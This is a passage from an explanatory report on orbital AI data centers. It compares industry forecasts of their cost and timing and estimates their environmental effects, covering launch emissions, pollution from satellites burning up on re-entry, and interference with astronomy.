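| Travis Beals, Google, October 2026 | Not cheaper than the ground within five years | Cost only; he gives no date after that |
| Amanda Peterson Corio, Google, reported in November 2026 | Up to 100 times as expensive as the ground | An upper limit, with no date or breakdown |
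| Elon Musk, SpaceX, January 2026 | The cheapest place for AI within two to three years | Cost, by January 2029 at the latest |
| SpaceX's filing to investors, 2026 | Deployment as early as 2028 | The first satellites, not their cost or number |

Corio, who heads data center energy at Google, gave her estimate of "up to 100 times" the cost on the ground at a conference, and TechRadar reports it secondhand. That figure seems too high for a mass-produced system. At today's $3,600 per kilogram, launching the reference design costs about $149,000 per kilowatt. Construction and chips bring the total to around $183,000 per kilowatt, five times the cost of a ground building and its chips. A factor of 100 is easy to believe for a single experimental satellite with one kilowatt of power. Corio may also have been thinking of energy alone, since launched power from a OneWeb satellite costs 45 to 240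 times as much as ground power today. She and Beals don't necessarily disagree, because the cost could be up to 100 times as high today and still be much lower in ten years. She advised people to "explore all the terrestrial options" first, and said that the US has enough power but takes too long to grant permits and approve grid connections.

Musk has also called space the "only way to scale" AI data centers, according to NPR. That claim is about how much capacity the ground can support, so it could be true even if computing in orbit cost more. His boldest forecast, as TechRadar describes it, is that the computing capacity SpaceX deploys in orbit each month will probably overtake terrestrial computing around the end of 2028. The forecast is more plausible if he is comparing orbit with SpaceX's own construction on the ground. The company planned to add at least 0.6 gigawatts on the ground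 in the second half of 2026, according to 瓦砾村夫, or at least 100 megawatts a month. Matching 100 megawatts a month in orbit would require launching 1,400 tons a month at SpaceX's target weight, or 14 Starship flights carrying 100 tons each, and matching the whole industry would take far more.

SpaceX was more careful in the documents for its stock market listing, warning investors that orbital data centers might never become commercially viable. It has a lot to gain from optimism, because it would sell both the launches and the computing. Google's interests are mixed because it needs cheap launches from SpaceX or a competitor, while its parent company, Alphabet, owned about 6 percent of SpaceX at the end of 2025.

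Forethought expects orbital computing to remain a negligible share of total computing before 2030, unless AI transforms the economy first. Elbert and colleagues expect orbital data centers to win 10 to 15 percent of the AI data center market by 2040 despite their higher cost, mainly from work that doesn't need an immediate answer and from governments that want to keep data out of foreign networks.

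### Environmental costs

An orbital data center would use no river water, farmland or grid power while it runs. Evaporative cooling on the ground can use around a liter of water per kilowatt-hour, or almost 9 billion liters a year for a one-gigawatt data center. Some ground data centers already avoid most of this water use by recirculating their coolant, but this usually takes more electricity.

NPR points out that rockets burn carbon-based fuels. Forethought puts Starship's propellant at 4,500 tons per launch, of which roughly 1,000 tons would be methane. Burning that methane produces about 2,700 tons of carbon dioxide, or 1.1 tons per kilowatt of computing if the rocket carries 100 tons of the reference design. On the ground, a kilowatt of computing plus cooling uses about 53,000 kilowatt-hours in five years, and generating that much electricity from gas would emit around 21 tons. The launch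 would emit about 5 percent as much. Wind or nuclear power, at perhaps 30 grams per kilowatt-hour, would emit 1.6 tons, so most of the advantage disappears if the ground data center runs on clean electricity.

This estimate omits methane leaks, the manufacture of the rocket and satellites, and the soot and water vapor that engines release in the upper atmosphere. Soot is a particular concern because it absorbs sunlight and can stay at that altitude for years. Methane engines should produce less soot than the Falcon 9's kerosene engines.

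Satellites also pollute the air when they burn up at the end of their lives. A gigawatt of the reference design weighs 41,400 tons. If operators replaced it every five years, about 8,300 tons would re-enter a year, three times the mass that Musk says all the world's rockets now carry to orbit each year. Meteoroids bring in a broadly similar mass, but only about 1 percent of it is aluminum, a common material in spacecraft. Burning aluminum forms fine oxide particles, which atmospheric scientists worry could speed up reactions that destroy ozone. ESPI calls large orbital units much more environmentally friendly than data centers on the ground. That seems likely for land and water, and for carbon where the ground site would burn gas, but nobody yet knows how much harm re-entry on this scale would do.

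*The $200/kg Threshold* lists interference with astronomy as well as the risk of collisions. Satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit are almost always sunlit, so they can leave bright streaks in telescope images. The orbit also limits the interference somewhat, because from a site near the equator, satellites at 650 kilometers are above the horizon only within about an hour and 40 minutes of sunrise or sunset, and the sky is not fully dark for much of that time. But they would be visible for longer from observatories closer to the poles, and astronomers who look for asteroids near the Sun have to work in twilight. A gigawatt of computing would need hundreds of clusters, and each would look like a moving patch of lights up to a third as wide as the Moon.
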